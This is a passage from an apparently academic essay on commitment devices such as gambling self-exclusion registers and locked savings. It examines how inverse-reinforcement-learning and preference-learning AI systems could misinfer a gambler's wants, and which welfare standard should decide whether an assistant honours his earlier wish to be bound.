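**Agreement with other measures.** Someone who wants to be bound should usually show it in other ways, for example by reporting that she does more of something than she would like. But the wrong measure can miss a real wish to be bound. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) gave people a tedious task with the option of reading a story. Between a quarter and a third wanted the story removed even though they expected to resist it. Presumably they found resisting unpleasant, which their behaviour with the story available would not have shown.

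**Approval afterwards.** Once people are free and the temptation has passed, they can say whether they are glad they were bound. But those for whom the device worked may be more willing to answer, and others may defend the decision because they made it.

The studies in the earlier sections applied these tests unevenly.

| | Pays | Refuses the opposite | Renews | Agrees with other measures | Approves afterwards |
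|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling registers | Free to join | Untested | Often | Yes, most users have gambling problems | Unclear, since few answered |
| Disulfiram | Accepts side effects | Untested | Often, though many stop | Untested | Untested |
| Pay for sobriety in Chennai | Yes, about a third | Untested | Yes | Mostly | Untested |
| Locked savings | Gives up a little interest | Untested | Partly, but inertia may explain it | Only among women | Untested |
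| Smoking contracts | Risks own money | Untested | Untested | Weakly | Three interviews |
| Gym contracts | Risks researchers' money | About half do not | Untested | Weakly | Untested |
| Screen-time limits | Yes, more than half | Untested | Yes, though a limit stays until removed | Yes | Partly, since many paid to keep it |

The sobriety payments and the screen-time limits pass the most tests. In both cases people had tried the device before the researchers asked what it was worth to them, which probably made their answers more reliable. The gym contracts do worst, but they are the only device that anyone tested against its opposite, and some of the others might have done badly on that test too.

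None of the five tests rules out social pressure. To do that, researchers would have to vary who knows about the device or who benefits from it, as in a choice between secret and joint savings accounts.

### Asking the same question three ways

The test of agreement can also apply to the choice itself. If people have a definite wish to be bound, they should express it whether they rank the options, put a price on them or choose between them, and they should give the same answers when asked again. Suchy and Toussaert designed an experiment at three Oxford colleges to test this.

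Students took on a challenge to eat less meat or refined carbohydrate at lunch for five days. They had to order all five lunches from one of three categories: vegetable-based, starchy, or meat and fish. The students compared seven versions of the ordering website, which differed only in the categories on offer. A longer menu gave them no extra variety and only let them put off choosing a category, so students who preferred a shorter menu were choosing to commit themselves in advance.

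Each student ranked the seven versions, stated how much money they would want to give up their place in the challenge under each one, and made 12 direct choices between a longer and a shorter menu. They then repeated all of this. Half the students, chosen at random, would receive the lunches, usually through a version of the website that depended on their answers. Students could prefer the longer menu, the shorter one or neither, so the questions did not steer them towards commitment.

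According to the plan, people answering at random would appear to prefer the shorter menu in 34% of comparisons when choosing directly, 42% when ranking and 46% when naming prices. A study could therefore find that a third of its participants "want commitment" even if they all answered at random.

According to the trial registry, Suchy and Toussaert completed the experiment in November 2024. The entry, last updated in August 2025, contains no results, paper or data, so it remains unknown whether commitment demand is stable across methods.

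The only figures in the plan come from a pilot of 91 people recruited online in 2022, which the researchers used to illustrate their analysis. All three methods agreed in 48% of comparisons, compared with the 13% expected from random answers. When people ranked the shorter menu higher, they still picked the longer one 36% of the time when choosing directly. If the main experiment found something similar, a single question would be a poor guide to whether a particular person wants to be bound. The pilot cannot show whether people give the same answer twice, because the researchers made up the second round of answers for the illustration.

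Disagreement between methods would not prove that people have no settled wish, either. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), a theoretical and experimental paper on choices and valuations, warns that simply comparing the shares of people who choose an option may mislead, because random errors can affect a choice and a price differently even when both come from the same preference.

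### Four claims that need different evidence

A person's use of a commitment device might be evidence about four things: whether she is in conflict with herself, which side she takes when calm, how strongly she takes it, and whether being bound leaves her better off. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

Carrera and colleagues offer a way to define the conflict by distinguishing how a person wants to behave in future, how she expects to behave and how she does behave. Without present bias, all three are the same. Someone who signs a contract to restrain herself expects to do something she does not want to do, and if she later does it, her expectation was right. The gambler's registration on the six-month register and his offshore bet are therefore better evidence of conflict together than either is alone, unless he registered only to satisfy his wife.

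To learn what someone prefers when calm, we have to know when they chose. The phone users who kept their limits are a good case, because any change took effect only the next day. The Chennai drivers were less likely to choose the sobriety payments when they had been drinking, and some gamblers register the morning after a loss. Unless we know what happened to the man just before he registered, we can't be sure he was calmer then than when he made his other choice.

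The easiest way to measure how strongly people want something is to put a price on it, as researchers did with the Chennai drivers and the phone users. The man registered for free and chose the shortest term. He might have accepted a longer term or paid a large fee, or he might have backed out if registering had cost £5.

Sincerely wanting a commitment device is neither necessary nor sufficient for benefiting from it. The researchers estimate that the gym contracts left the people who took them worse off on average, while most of the Mexican pawnshop borrowers refused instalments that would probably have saved them money.

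Researchers can study this by asking people how much they want a device and then assigning it at random, which DiTraglia and colleagues describe as a "selective trial". They can then compare its effect on the eager and the reluctant. But they still need a standard for what counts as better off. Bryan and colleagues describe one approach, associated with the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, that treats both the decision to commit and the later choice as correct in their circumstances. On that view, the commitment improves the person's welfare because they chose it first. The other approach treats one of the two choices as a mistake, so somebody has to decide which. The first approach would count the register as a benefit to the gambler just because he signed it, while the second would require evidence about his finances, his health and how much he enjoys betting.

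## How a preference-learning algorithm would read these choices

An economist can ask people why they signed up for a commitment device, but an AI system that learns from behaviour may have only a record of their actions, such as the gambler's registration on the first and his payment request on the twentieth. To infer preferences from that record, the system needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. Depending on the assumption, it could infer that the gambler loves gambling or that he wants to stop.

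### Finding the reward behind the behaviour

The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. A reward function scores every action in every situation. In chess, for example, a win might score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and a system learns by trial and error to earn as high a total as it can. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with introducing the inverse method in 2000, and show that economists independently arrived at very similar mathematics.

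A system that has learned people's reward function can work out what they would want in situations missing from its examples, which a system that only copies them can't do. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Assuming that people choose well is fairly safe in that case, since few travellers are tempted to take a route they know is worse.

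The learner guesses a reward function, works out how a person with those rewards would behave, compares the result with the record, and adjusts the guess. The middle step requires a theory of how people plan. Most methods assume that people pick the best plan apart from random slips, which gives the rule

probability of choosing an action ∝ exp(α × value of the action)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and the value includes everything the action leads to later. When α is 0 the person chooses at random, and when it is very large they always choose the best action.

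If α is 2.2 and a man gambles on nine Saturdays out of ten, the formula implies that he values an evening's gambling 1 unit more than an evening at home, since exp(2.2) is about 9, which matches his odds of 9 to 1. If he gambled on 99 Saturdays out of 100, the gap would have to be about 2.1 units. Under this assumption, the more often somebody gambles, the more they must like it.

The man whose β is 0.5 also finds gambling worth +1 at the door, although the harm of 10 outweighs the pleasure of 6. A learner that ignores present bias but knows the pleasure is 6 will wrongly infer that the harm is 5, because that is the only value that makes gambling worth +1.

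Real gambling records would also mislead a preference-learning algorithm. Players on the French poker site were losing about thirty times as much as the comparison group just before they excluded themselves. An algorithm trained only on data from those weeks would infer that the players about to exclude themselves were the ones who most wanted to play.

The registration should count as evidence that the man does not plan consistently, because a consistent planner never gains by removing their own options. But the learner can treat it as one of the random slips, or attribute it to a change it could not observe. Rawat and Rust describe unobserved changes as economists' standard explanation for behaviour that looks erratic, since a person usually knows more about their own situation than an observer does. For example, the man may have been short of money on the 1st and received his wages on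 the 19th. That may well happen, but a learner that always explains registrations this way will never learn anything from them about self-control.

People may also be unsure how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. The paper proves that particular algorithms can infer the person's rewards with guaranteed accuracy in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. This approach might suit a new gambler who is finding out how well he resists temptation. It would not help with a present-biased gambler who keeps giving in, because it assumes that the person's choices improve over time.

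### Planners who give in, and planners who take the long way round

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replaced the assumption that people plan well with one that allows for temptation. They give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

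The simulated people divide the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 today, but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30. This formula, called hyperbolic discounting, differs from the β formula but produces the same kind of reversal. Some of the simulated people are naive about these reversals, and others are sophisticated.

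The researchers put these planners on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One branch is beside the shortest route to the café. As an invented example, suppose k is 1, the donuts are worth 10 and a café meal is worth 22. The café is eight steps away and the donut shop beside the route is five.

| | Value of the donuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
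| At the start | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.7 | 22 ÷ 9 = 2.4 |
| One step from the donut shop | 10 ÷ 2 = 5.0 | 22 ÷ 5 = 4.4 |
| At the start, by a ten-step route that avoids the donut shop | | 22 ÷ 11 = 2.0 |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route and ends up eating donuts. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that on the short route she would end up at the donut shop, an outcome worth 1.7 to her at the start, so she takes the ten-step route, which is worth 2.0. Her detour is a small commitment device, since she walks two extra steps to keep the donuts out of easy reach.

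The learner then infers the café's value from each choice. If donuts are worth 10 and k is 1, the café must be worth more than 15 to Alice, or she would not have set out for it, and less than 25, or she would not have stopped on the way. Beth's detour narrows the range to about 18 to 25. Below 18 she would have gone straight for the donuts, and above 25 she could have walked past them safely. The detour shows what she prefers, that she expects to be tempted, and roughly how strong the temptation is.

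Evans and colleagues' algorithm is not given k or the value of the donuts. It calculates how probable the observed walk is under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type of planner, then updates the probability of each combination accordingly. Other explanations of the detour remain possible. For instance, if the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have headed there without knowing it was closed, then settled for the café.

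In their main test, the researchers gave the learner three walks by the same person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café by the long route. It estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café, so the one detour narrowly outweighed the two visits to the donut shop. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and had to treat the walk to the café as a random slip. The estimated probability that she preferred the café rose when the researchers set a lower initial probability that people choose very randomly.

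The researchers also showed the three walks to 50 people, 54% of whom thought that the walker preferred the café. They present this as agreement with the learner, but given their 7-point margin of error, the judges may have been evenly split. The share of people who reach a conclusion is also a different quantity from one learner's confidence in it.

The other comparisons are better evidence of how people reason. When 120 people knew that the walker usually chose the café and was familiar with the area, they rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants without this background had to supply their own explanations. They suggested more often that the walker didn't know about a shop or preferred one branch than that temptation was involved, and the learner also ranked these explanations above temptation.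 Someone who knows only that a man signed a gambling register has about as little background, so temptation should not be the only explanation they consider.

Neither the naive nor the sophisticated planner fits the gambler well. A naive man would see no need to register. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that a sophisticated planner never abandons a goal partway, because she correctly predicts whether she will reach it. Unless his urges vary unpredictably from night to night, a sophisticated man would have foreseen that he would use the offshore site, and would not have relied on a register that couldn't keep him from it. Somebody who registers and then bets is more likely to be partly naive. An algorithm that includes only the two pure types would have to treat either the registration or the bet as random.

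### Platforms that mistake use for enjoyment

An assistant can do harm if its model of a person's preferences leaves out temptation. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models a dieter as two systems. The impulsive system 1 values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the deliberate system 2 values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. System 2 makes the choice, but overriding the impulse takes effort, which lowers the value of choosing the smoothie by ψ (psi). Eating the donut is therefore worth −1 and drinking the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the dieter takes the smoothie only if ψ is below 2.

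When the dieter is choosing tomorrow's snack, the impulse is weaker, because system 1 discounts the future more steeply than system 2. With the discount rates in Peysakhovich's simulations, the dieter chooses the smoothie whenever ψ is below 3.3. So a dieter with a ψ of 3 eats a donut today but orders a kale smoothie for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich simulated dieters walking on a grid with one donut and one smoothie. Those who started far from the donut walked around it to the smoothie, and those who started beside the donut ate it. He then gave 50 of these walks to a learning algorithm that assumed the dieters planned well. It inferred that they liked donuts, because its model had no other way to explain why any of them ate one. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer a donut to someone who would have been better off with nothing. An algorithm with the correct two-system model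 inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

A learner that accounts for temptation can still go wrong if it uses the wrong model of it. Peysakhovich used two versions of the model, which differ in whether system 1 anticipates that system 2 will intervene later. When he applied one version to dieters who followed the other, the learner again drew the wrong conclusion. The reverse mismatch caused less error. His claim that the donut makes the dieter worse off also assumes, as he acknowledges, that system 2's values are the person's true ones.

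Online platforms face the same problem on a much larger scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. They assume the platform is run only to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed.

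In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item there is a probability q that she still has a considered interest in continuing. While that interest lasts, each item is worth v to her, and an item's worth of time spent elsewhere is worth W. There is also a probability p that an item hooks her, so that she automatically goes on to the next one whether or not she wants to. The researchers call p "moreishness". On average,

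her benefit from a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

and she stays away altogether if the benefit would be negative. The table applies these formulas with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0 |
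| Too moreish | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0, because she quits | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A platform that records only the number of items viewed cannot tell whether a user gained 4 from her visit or nothing. If it makes its content steadily harder to stop viewing, use will grow until the user suddenly leaves for good. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

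The researchers also suggest how a platform could learn more. It could survey its users, or check whether fewer people visit while those who remain stay longer. It could also look at who chooses a restriction, such as a reminder to take a break. If more people add these reminders as the platform tunes its content to hold their attention, the platform can infer that the extra use is making them worse off. They add that such conclusions depend on the designer's beliefs about how a feature affects people, and "cannot be inferred from data alone". For example, someone might add break reminders because a friend recommended them.

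### The gambler's record, with invented numbers

Bayesian reasoning shows how much a registration can change a learner's view and how much that change depends on the learner's assumptions. Suppose the learner considers only three explanations of why a man gambles often. He may simply like gambling. He may prefer not to gamble but give in to temptation. Or he may like gambling but be someone who would enrol on a register under pressure, perhaps from his wife. The probabilities below are invented.

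| | Likes gambling | Tempted | Likes it, enrols under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that such a man enrols | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Probability after he enrols** | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Chance that such a man then breaches | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **Probability after he breaches** | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Chance that such a man stays enrolled when free to leave | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
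| **Probability after he stays** | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

The learner updates each hypothesis's probability by multiplying it by the chance of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. For the enrolment, the products are 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003, 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, which add up to 0.063. The second hypothesis's probability therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.04 ÷ 0.063, or about 0.63.

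Enrolling nearly rules out the explanation that he simply likes gambling, because men like that hardly ever enrol. It does much less to separate temptation from pressure. After the breach, the two explanations in which he likes gambling have a combined probability of 0.51, so the assistant handling his payment on the twentieth gives almost even odds that he wants to gamble.

Staying enrolled raises the odds of temptation over pressure by more than the breach lowers them. Before the breach, temptation was twice as probable as pressure. Tempted men breach four times in ten and pressured men seven times in ten, so the breach lowers the ratio to about 1.1. But tempted men stay enrolled nine times in ten and pressured men only four, which raises it to about 2.6. Under these assumptions, a breach is weak evidence of which kind of man he is, because all three kinds breach fairly often. Staying enrolled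 when he could leave is stronger evidence, because it is common only among tempted men.

The answer changes considerably when one assumption does.

| Change to the assumptions | Probability that he is tempted, after the breach | After he stays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Men who simply like gambling enrol with probability 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Tempted men breach with probability 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
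| Men stay enrolled unless they apply to leave, so the chances of staying are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

If people who simply like gambling enrol ten times as often as the original table assumes, that becomes the most probable explanation after the breach, with a probability of 0.47. Such a rate is plausible, because the gym study found that many people accepted contracts they had no good reason to want. If tempted men breach eight times in ten, the breach slightly raises the probability of temptation instead of lowering it. The Swedish surveys make this plausible, because most of the people who breached had gambling problems. And if leaving the register requires an application, as it does in the Czech Republic, staying on it barely changes the result.

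A learner could estimate some of these numbers from data, such as how many gamblers enrol and how many of those breach. It could not estimate separate rates for tempted and pressured men without data on each man's type. The calculation also treats events as independent given the man's type. In reality, a breach might lead his wife to insist that he stay on the register, and his staying would then be evidence of pressure. The calculation also cannot identify an explanation missing from the list, such as a gambler excluding himself for the spring to save for a trip to Las Vegas.

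### What behaviour alone cannot settle

More data would not remove the need for such assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns any set of wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's good sense and biases. The actions are a learner's only data, and many different pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same actions. The table applies this argument to the gambler.

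| What he wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To stay at home | Sensibly, apart from a strong pull towards immediate pleasure |
| Nothing at all | He acts as he does whatever he wants |
| To register on the first and to bet on the twentieth | Perfectly |
| Neither to register on the first nor to bet on the twentieth | He always does what he wants least |
| To gamble | He behaves exactly as a man with the opposite wish and a strong pull towards immediate pleasure would |

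All five explanations fit everything he has done and will do. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner can already predict what he would do in any situation. Even then, any reward function fits his behaviour if the learner pairs it with a suitable planner. They also apply an earlier result showing that, whatever an AI in this position does, under some reward function it does at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

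When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but that fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it. The second, third and fourth explanations are among the shortest, because a program that already contains the man's behaviour needs only a line or two more to specify that he wants whatever he does. The believable explanation has to be longer, since it must specify how strong the pull is, when it operates and which of his choices are mistakes. The last explanation is almost exactly as long as the believable one, because it reverses both the wants and the planner. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot settle even whether he wants to gamble or to stay at home.

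People still infer each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible choice, which they did not learn from observation alone. The researchers call these normative assumptions and think a few modest ones might let a learner infer the rest. Evans and colleagues assumed several, including that people pursue their own rewards and that their bias takes a particular form.

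Even when an analyst knows the form of a person's bias, the person's choices may not reveal its strength. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) shows this for deadlines. The paper assumes the β formula and an analyst who knows exactly how likely a person is to finish a task, such as a tax return, on each day before it is due, but not how unpleasant the task would be on each day. Heidhues and Strack prove that the same pattern can come from a person with any β, including one with no present bias who is waiting for a convenient day. In one of their examples, the person has no present bias, but the analyst's best estimate of β falls between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the shape of the distribution the analyst assumes for the task's daily unpleasantness.

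### Whether a commitment device is different

A commitment device seems to solve this problem, because the person appears to declare which of their later choices will be mistakes. Peysakhovich cites people's willingness to pay to lose options as evidence against the theory that they plan consistently.

Heidhues and Strack's results also suggest that an analyst can narrow the possible values of β by learning how much a sophisticated person would pay each day to keep the task open. In their example, five days of such answers were almost useless, but twenty were enough to estimate β closely if the analyst already knew the person's ordinary discount rate.

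In their model, where the daily cost follows the same pattern throughout, a present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, so students who set themselves early deadlines must either have some other kind of preference or expect their circumstances to change. A deadline could be worth having in Laibson's example of the chore, which, unlike their model, includes a daily cost of delay. Whether an early deadline is a sign of present bias therefore depends on details that can't be inferred from the deadline alone.

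Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies unchanged to commitment devices. Their learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, including when offered a register, a locked account or a contract. Registering is one more action, so the hypothesis that the man wants to register on the first and bet on the twentieth fits his behavior perfectly. This explanation is absurd because we believe people rarely want to register for its own sake, but that belief is a normative assumption, even if most people would accept it without hesitation. The learner needs this assumption to infer anything from the device about what he wants. Once the learner has it, the device is powerful evidence, as the drop from 0.60 to 0.05 in the invented example showed.

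A learner could instead treat the registration as testimony, as if the man had said that he gambles against his better judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's views of their own rationality can settle the matter, because those views vary with culture and even with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. The gambler might call his betting a weakness the morning after a loss and harmless fun a week later. The learner would have to decide which statement to believe, and the statements are themselves behaviour that it has to interpret.

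Evidence about how a person reached a choice might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his manner that his are better. Her call fits both explanations, though the wishes are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. For a gambler, the equivalent would be psychological or brain data, but somebody would still have to establish which signals represented wishes and which represented urges.

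### Letting people say what counts as a bias

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post on controlling AI systems, Stuart Armstrong proposes that an AI start from a person's revealed preferences and correct them for bias, counting something as a bias only if it is one according to the person's own higher-order preferences. He distinguishes influences that people would rather not have on their decisions, such as prejudice or worry, from properties they would like their decisions to have but often lack, such as consistency over time.

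If a bias is an influence that a person wishes were weaker, the AI should interpret men's choices differently even when they behave the same way. The pull of an evening's gambling raises its value from −2 to +1. For Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants not to want to gamble, this pull is a bias, and the AI should discount the betting it causes. For the willing addict it is not a bias, however small his β. If a man wishes that his guilt weighed less with him, the guilt is the bias, and the AI should discount a registration he made out of guilt.

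Armstrong also allows for preferences about higher-order preferences. Most people would agree that their choice between two desserts shouldn't depend on whether the restaurant also offers a third. Someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this rule, because she would take a smaller one if the largest were gone. She would probably endorse the politeness and make an exception to the rule. To keep his model simple, Armstrong assumes that higher levels always override lower ones, but that priority needs its own argument. He admits that it is unclear how to weigh levels against each other, for example when avoiding procrastination would also reduce someone's imagination.

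The limit on what behaviour can show still applies to this proposal. It makes the normative assumption that people's own endorsements decide what is a mistake, but the AI has to find out what they endorse. A registration is only indirect evidence of that, as the man saving for Las Vegas shows. The AI would also need to know what people think of the urge itself, which it could learn by asking them.

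Asking people about their preferences creates a further risk, because the AI's choice of questions can influence which preferences they endorse. "Do you regret last night's losses?" and "Did you enjoy yourself?" could lead the same man to different conclusions about his gambling. Armstrong suggests relying on data that the AI could not have influenced, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, or on what they would have endorsed if asked during that time. The second option has the same problem, because the AI still has to choose the imaginary questions. He also advises keeping close to the higher-order preferences that people hold most strongly.

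Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether people have a fixed set of preferences. They draw on research in psychology and economics to describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to general values, and as changing through experience, including the experience of being asked about them. The invented example assumed that the gambler was the same kind of man throughout. But he might register to placate his wife, find that he likes his free Saturdays, and want the block for himself by the end of the term. None of the three explanations would then be right for the whole period, and the learner would wrongly treat his breach in the first month as evidence about what he wants in the sixth.

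## Whether the choice to be bound should overrule the later one

On the twentieth, the AI assistant has to approve or hold up the gambler's payment to the offshore site. Even if it were sure that he was giving in to temptation, it would still have to decide whether what he wanted on the first has authority over what he wants now. Some economists and philosophers side with the earlier choice, and some think neither choice has more authority. Others count every choice except those made by a faulty process, or judge what people want by the sets of options they prefer rather than by single acts.

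### Siding with the earlier choice

Behavioural economists usually judge a person's welfare by the preferences she holds before the moment of choice. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used this standard in their work on procrastination. They imagine her at a time when she has nothing to decide and gives every future day equal weight. β then drops out, and an evening's gambling, which brings pleasure of 6 and harm of 10, is worth −4.

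The case for this standard is that the bet looks good to him only at the door, when the pleasure is close. Its being close does not make the evening any better for him.

Critics reply that the standard is unfair to the person's later selves, who have to live by an earlier self's wishes. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) compares the standard with a rule that approves a change only if it leaves none of the person's successive selves worse off. It shows that the standard and the rule agree once the person has enough separate moments of choice, and in some applications three are enough. The gambler example, with a β of 0.5, illustrates how the two can agree.

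| When he judges | Value to him of a ban on one evening | Value to him of a ban on two evenings running |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | +2 | +4 |
| The first evening | −1 | +1 |
| The next evening | +10 | +9 |
| The day after that | 0 | +10 |

A ban for one evening leaves the man at the door 1 unit worse off. If it also covers the following evening, he gains 2 from the second evening's ban, so even he prefers the longer ban. Without it, he would be suffering the first night's harm of 10 by the second evening, which outweighs the 1 unit that gambling again is worth to him.

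But this agreement covers the ban as a whole. On any evening, an exemption for tonight and a ban from tomorrow would suit the gambler best. He may be asking for that on the twentieth, and granting it whenever he asks would leave him with no ban.

Another reason to side with the registration is that it may express the gambler's attitude to his urge to bet. In Frankfurt's terms, the unwilling gambler wants his desire to stay at home to prevail, so the bet goes against his will. DesRoches sets stricter conditions in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*. A person has a value commitment, such as a commitment to his health, if he feels positively about it, believes he has good reasons for it, and holds it steadily from one situation to the next. DesRoches treats preferences based on such a commitment as a kind of meta-preference, and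 satisfying them as evidence that the person is better off.

Neither argument favours a choice merely because it came first or is binding. Someone who joins a gambling register in despair on Monday and regrets it by Friday has not shown a steady commitment. DesRoches also thinks it is better to keep to a plan by resolve than by binding oneself. In his example, Joe has decided to eat fruit at a cafeteria but craves cake. He could drink a litre of water beforehand to weaken the craving, or he could stick to his decision. He eats fruit either way, but resolve spares him the discomfort of the water. DesRoches leaves aside the dispute over when resolve is possible, and people who join a gambling register presumably doubt that it is possible for them.

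A person's judgement at the moment of temptation may matter more than the commitment he signed. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, examines Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's claim that small changes in how choices are presented, called nudges, can make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden distinguishes preferences that people acknowledge even as they fail to act on them from preferences they would have had if they had reasoned perfectly. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that was spoiling his dinner guests' appetites, and they thanked him at once. Sugden finds it natural to infer that they had wanted to stop even as they ate. By contrast, a man who has eaten fatty food for years because he thinks it sensible has not acted against his own judgement, even if his doctor thinks he is wrong.

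In a master's thesis, *A Critique on Sugden's Use of Self-Control*, Lever (2021) argues that Sugden identifies self-control problems the same way Frankfurt does. If so, the assistant should care what the gambler thinks as he types in his card number. If he admits that he shouldn't be doing this, he still has the wish that led him to register. If he says that he registered in a bad mood and has changed his mind, the case for overruling him is weaker, though a strong urge to gamble would also give him a motive to say so.

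### Two selves and no referee

Schelling opens his 1982 lecture with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg, and three seamen hold him down while the ship's blacksmith approaches with a hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but he begs them not to burn him. They do it anyway, and he later shows no resentment.

Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he began to doubt what his thanks would prove. He could be brave about the burning because he was not about to be burned. If the other leg became infected, he might take back his thanks for fear of being burned again. He concluded that he could not weigh an hour of agony against the rest of his life, just as he could not weigh one person's pain against another's survival. He still sides with the Ahab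 who wants to live, but he does not claim to have measured which choice is better.

Schelling also thinks it may be a mistake to look for the real self. He imagines a patient who begs every night to die and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. "Both selves can be authentic," he writes, and the problem is then how to deal fairly with two selves whose needs conflict. He also points out that people who write about self-command are not impartial, because they write when they are awake and nobody speaks for the self who would rather stay in bed.

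On this view, the man at the betting site is as much the gambler as the man who registered. The assistant still has to choose between them, because approving the payment satisfies one and thwarts the other. Most people, including Schelling, side with the sober man when he and his drunken self disagree about the car keys. Schelling's reason is that other people have to share the road and the house with him, which holds whichever self is real. The gambler's wife has a similar interest, and blocking the bet would serve it.

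Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the idea that a consistent set of true preferences lies beneath people's inconsistent choices. They argue that economists who correct choices for error picture a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this agent. They begin with choices that look irrational together, though neither is clearly a mistake. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug asked for a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12.

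They then ask readers to imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, so he knows exactly how cake affects his health and how much he would enjoy it, and he could resist it if he decided to. But there may be no calculation that tells him how much enjoyment to give up for his health, so he could keep choosing whichever is more prominent without making an error. A gambler with the same powers would know the odds and his bank balance perfectly, but might still find that nothing determines how much an exciting Saturday is worth, which the example settled only by using invented values of 6 and 10.

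This objection is weaker for people who use commitment devices than for cafeteria customers like Joe, who has never asked anyone to move the cake. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two modes of decision may reasonably describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Many people on gambling registers resemble that drug user more than they resemble Joe.

Defenders of corrected preferences have also replied to the charge that they believe in a hidden agent. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that the approach requires only structural rationality, which philosophers usually understand as consistency among a person's attitudes, not an inner reasoner who produces it. Sunstein (2024) answers Sugden's title question with "yes", citing evidence from many countries that people do, at least in some sense, want such nudges. Thaler and Sunstein had already pointed out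 that hardly anyone makes a New Year's resolution to smoke more. In a commentary on household saving, Sugden recalls their figures that two thirds of employees call their savings rate too low and only 1% call it too high. He remarks that the take-up of commitment accounts "may seem" to support the same reading. The gym study supports his caution, since about three in ten members accepted a contract to exercise less. The assistant also cannot tell from evidence about what most people want whether this man wants his payment stopped.

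### Counting every choice except the faulty ones

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without overruling anyone's choices. Roughly, they count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The gambler chose an evening at home when he signed the register and chose the bet when the evening came, so neither option counts as better.

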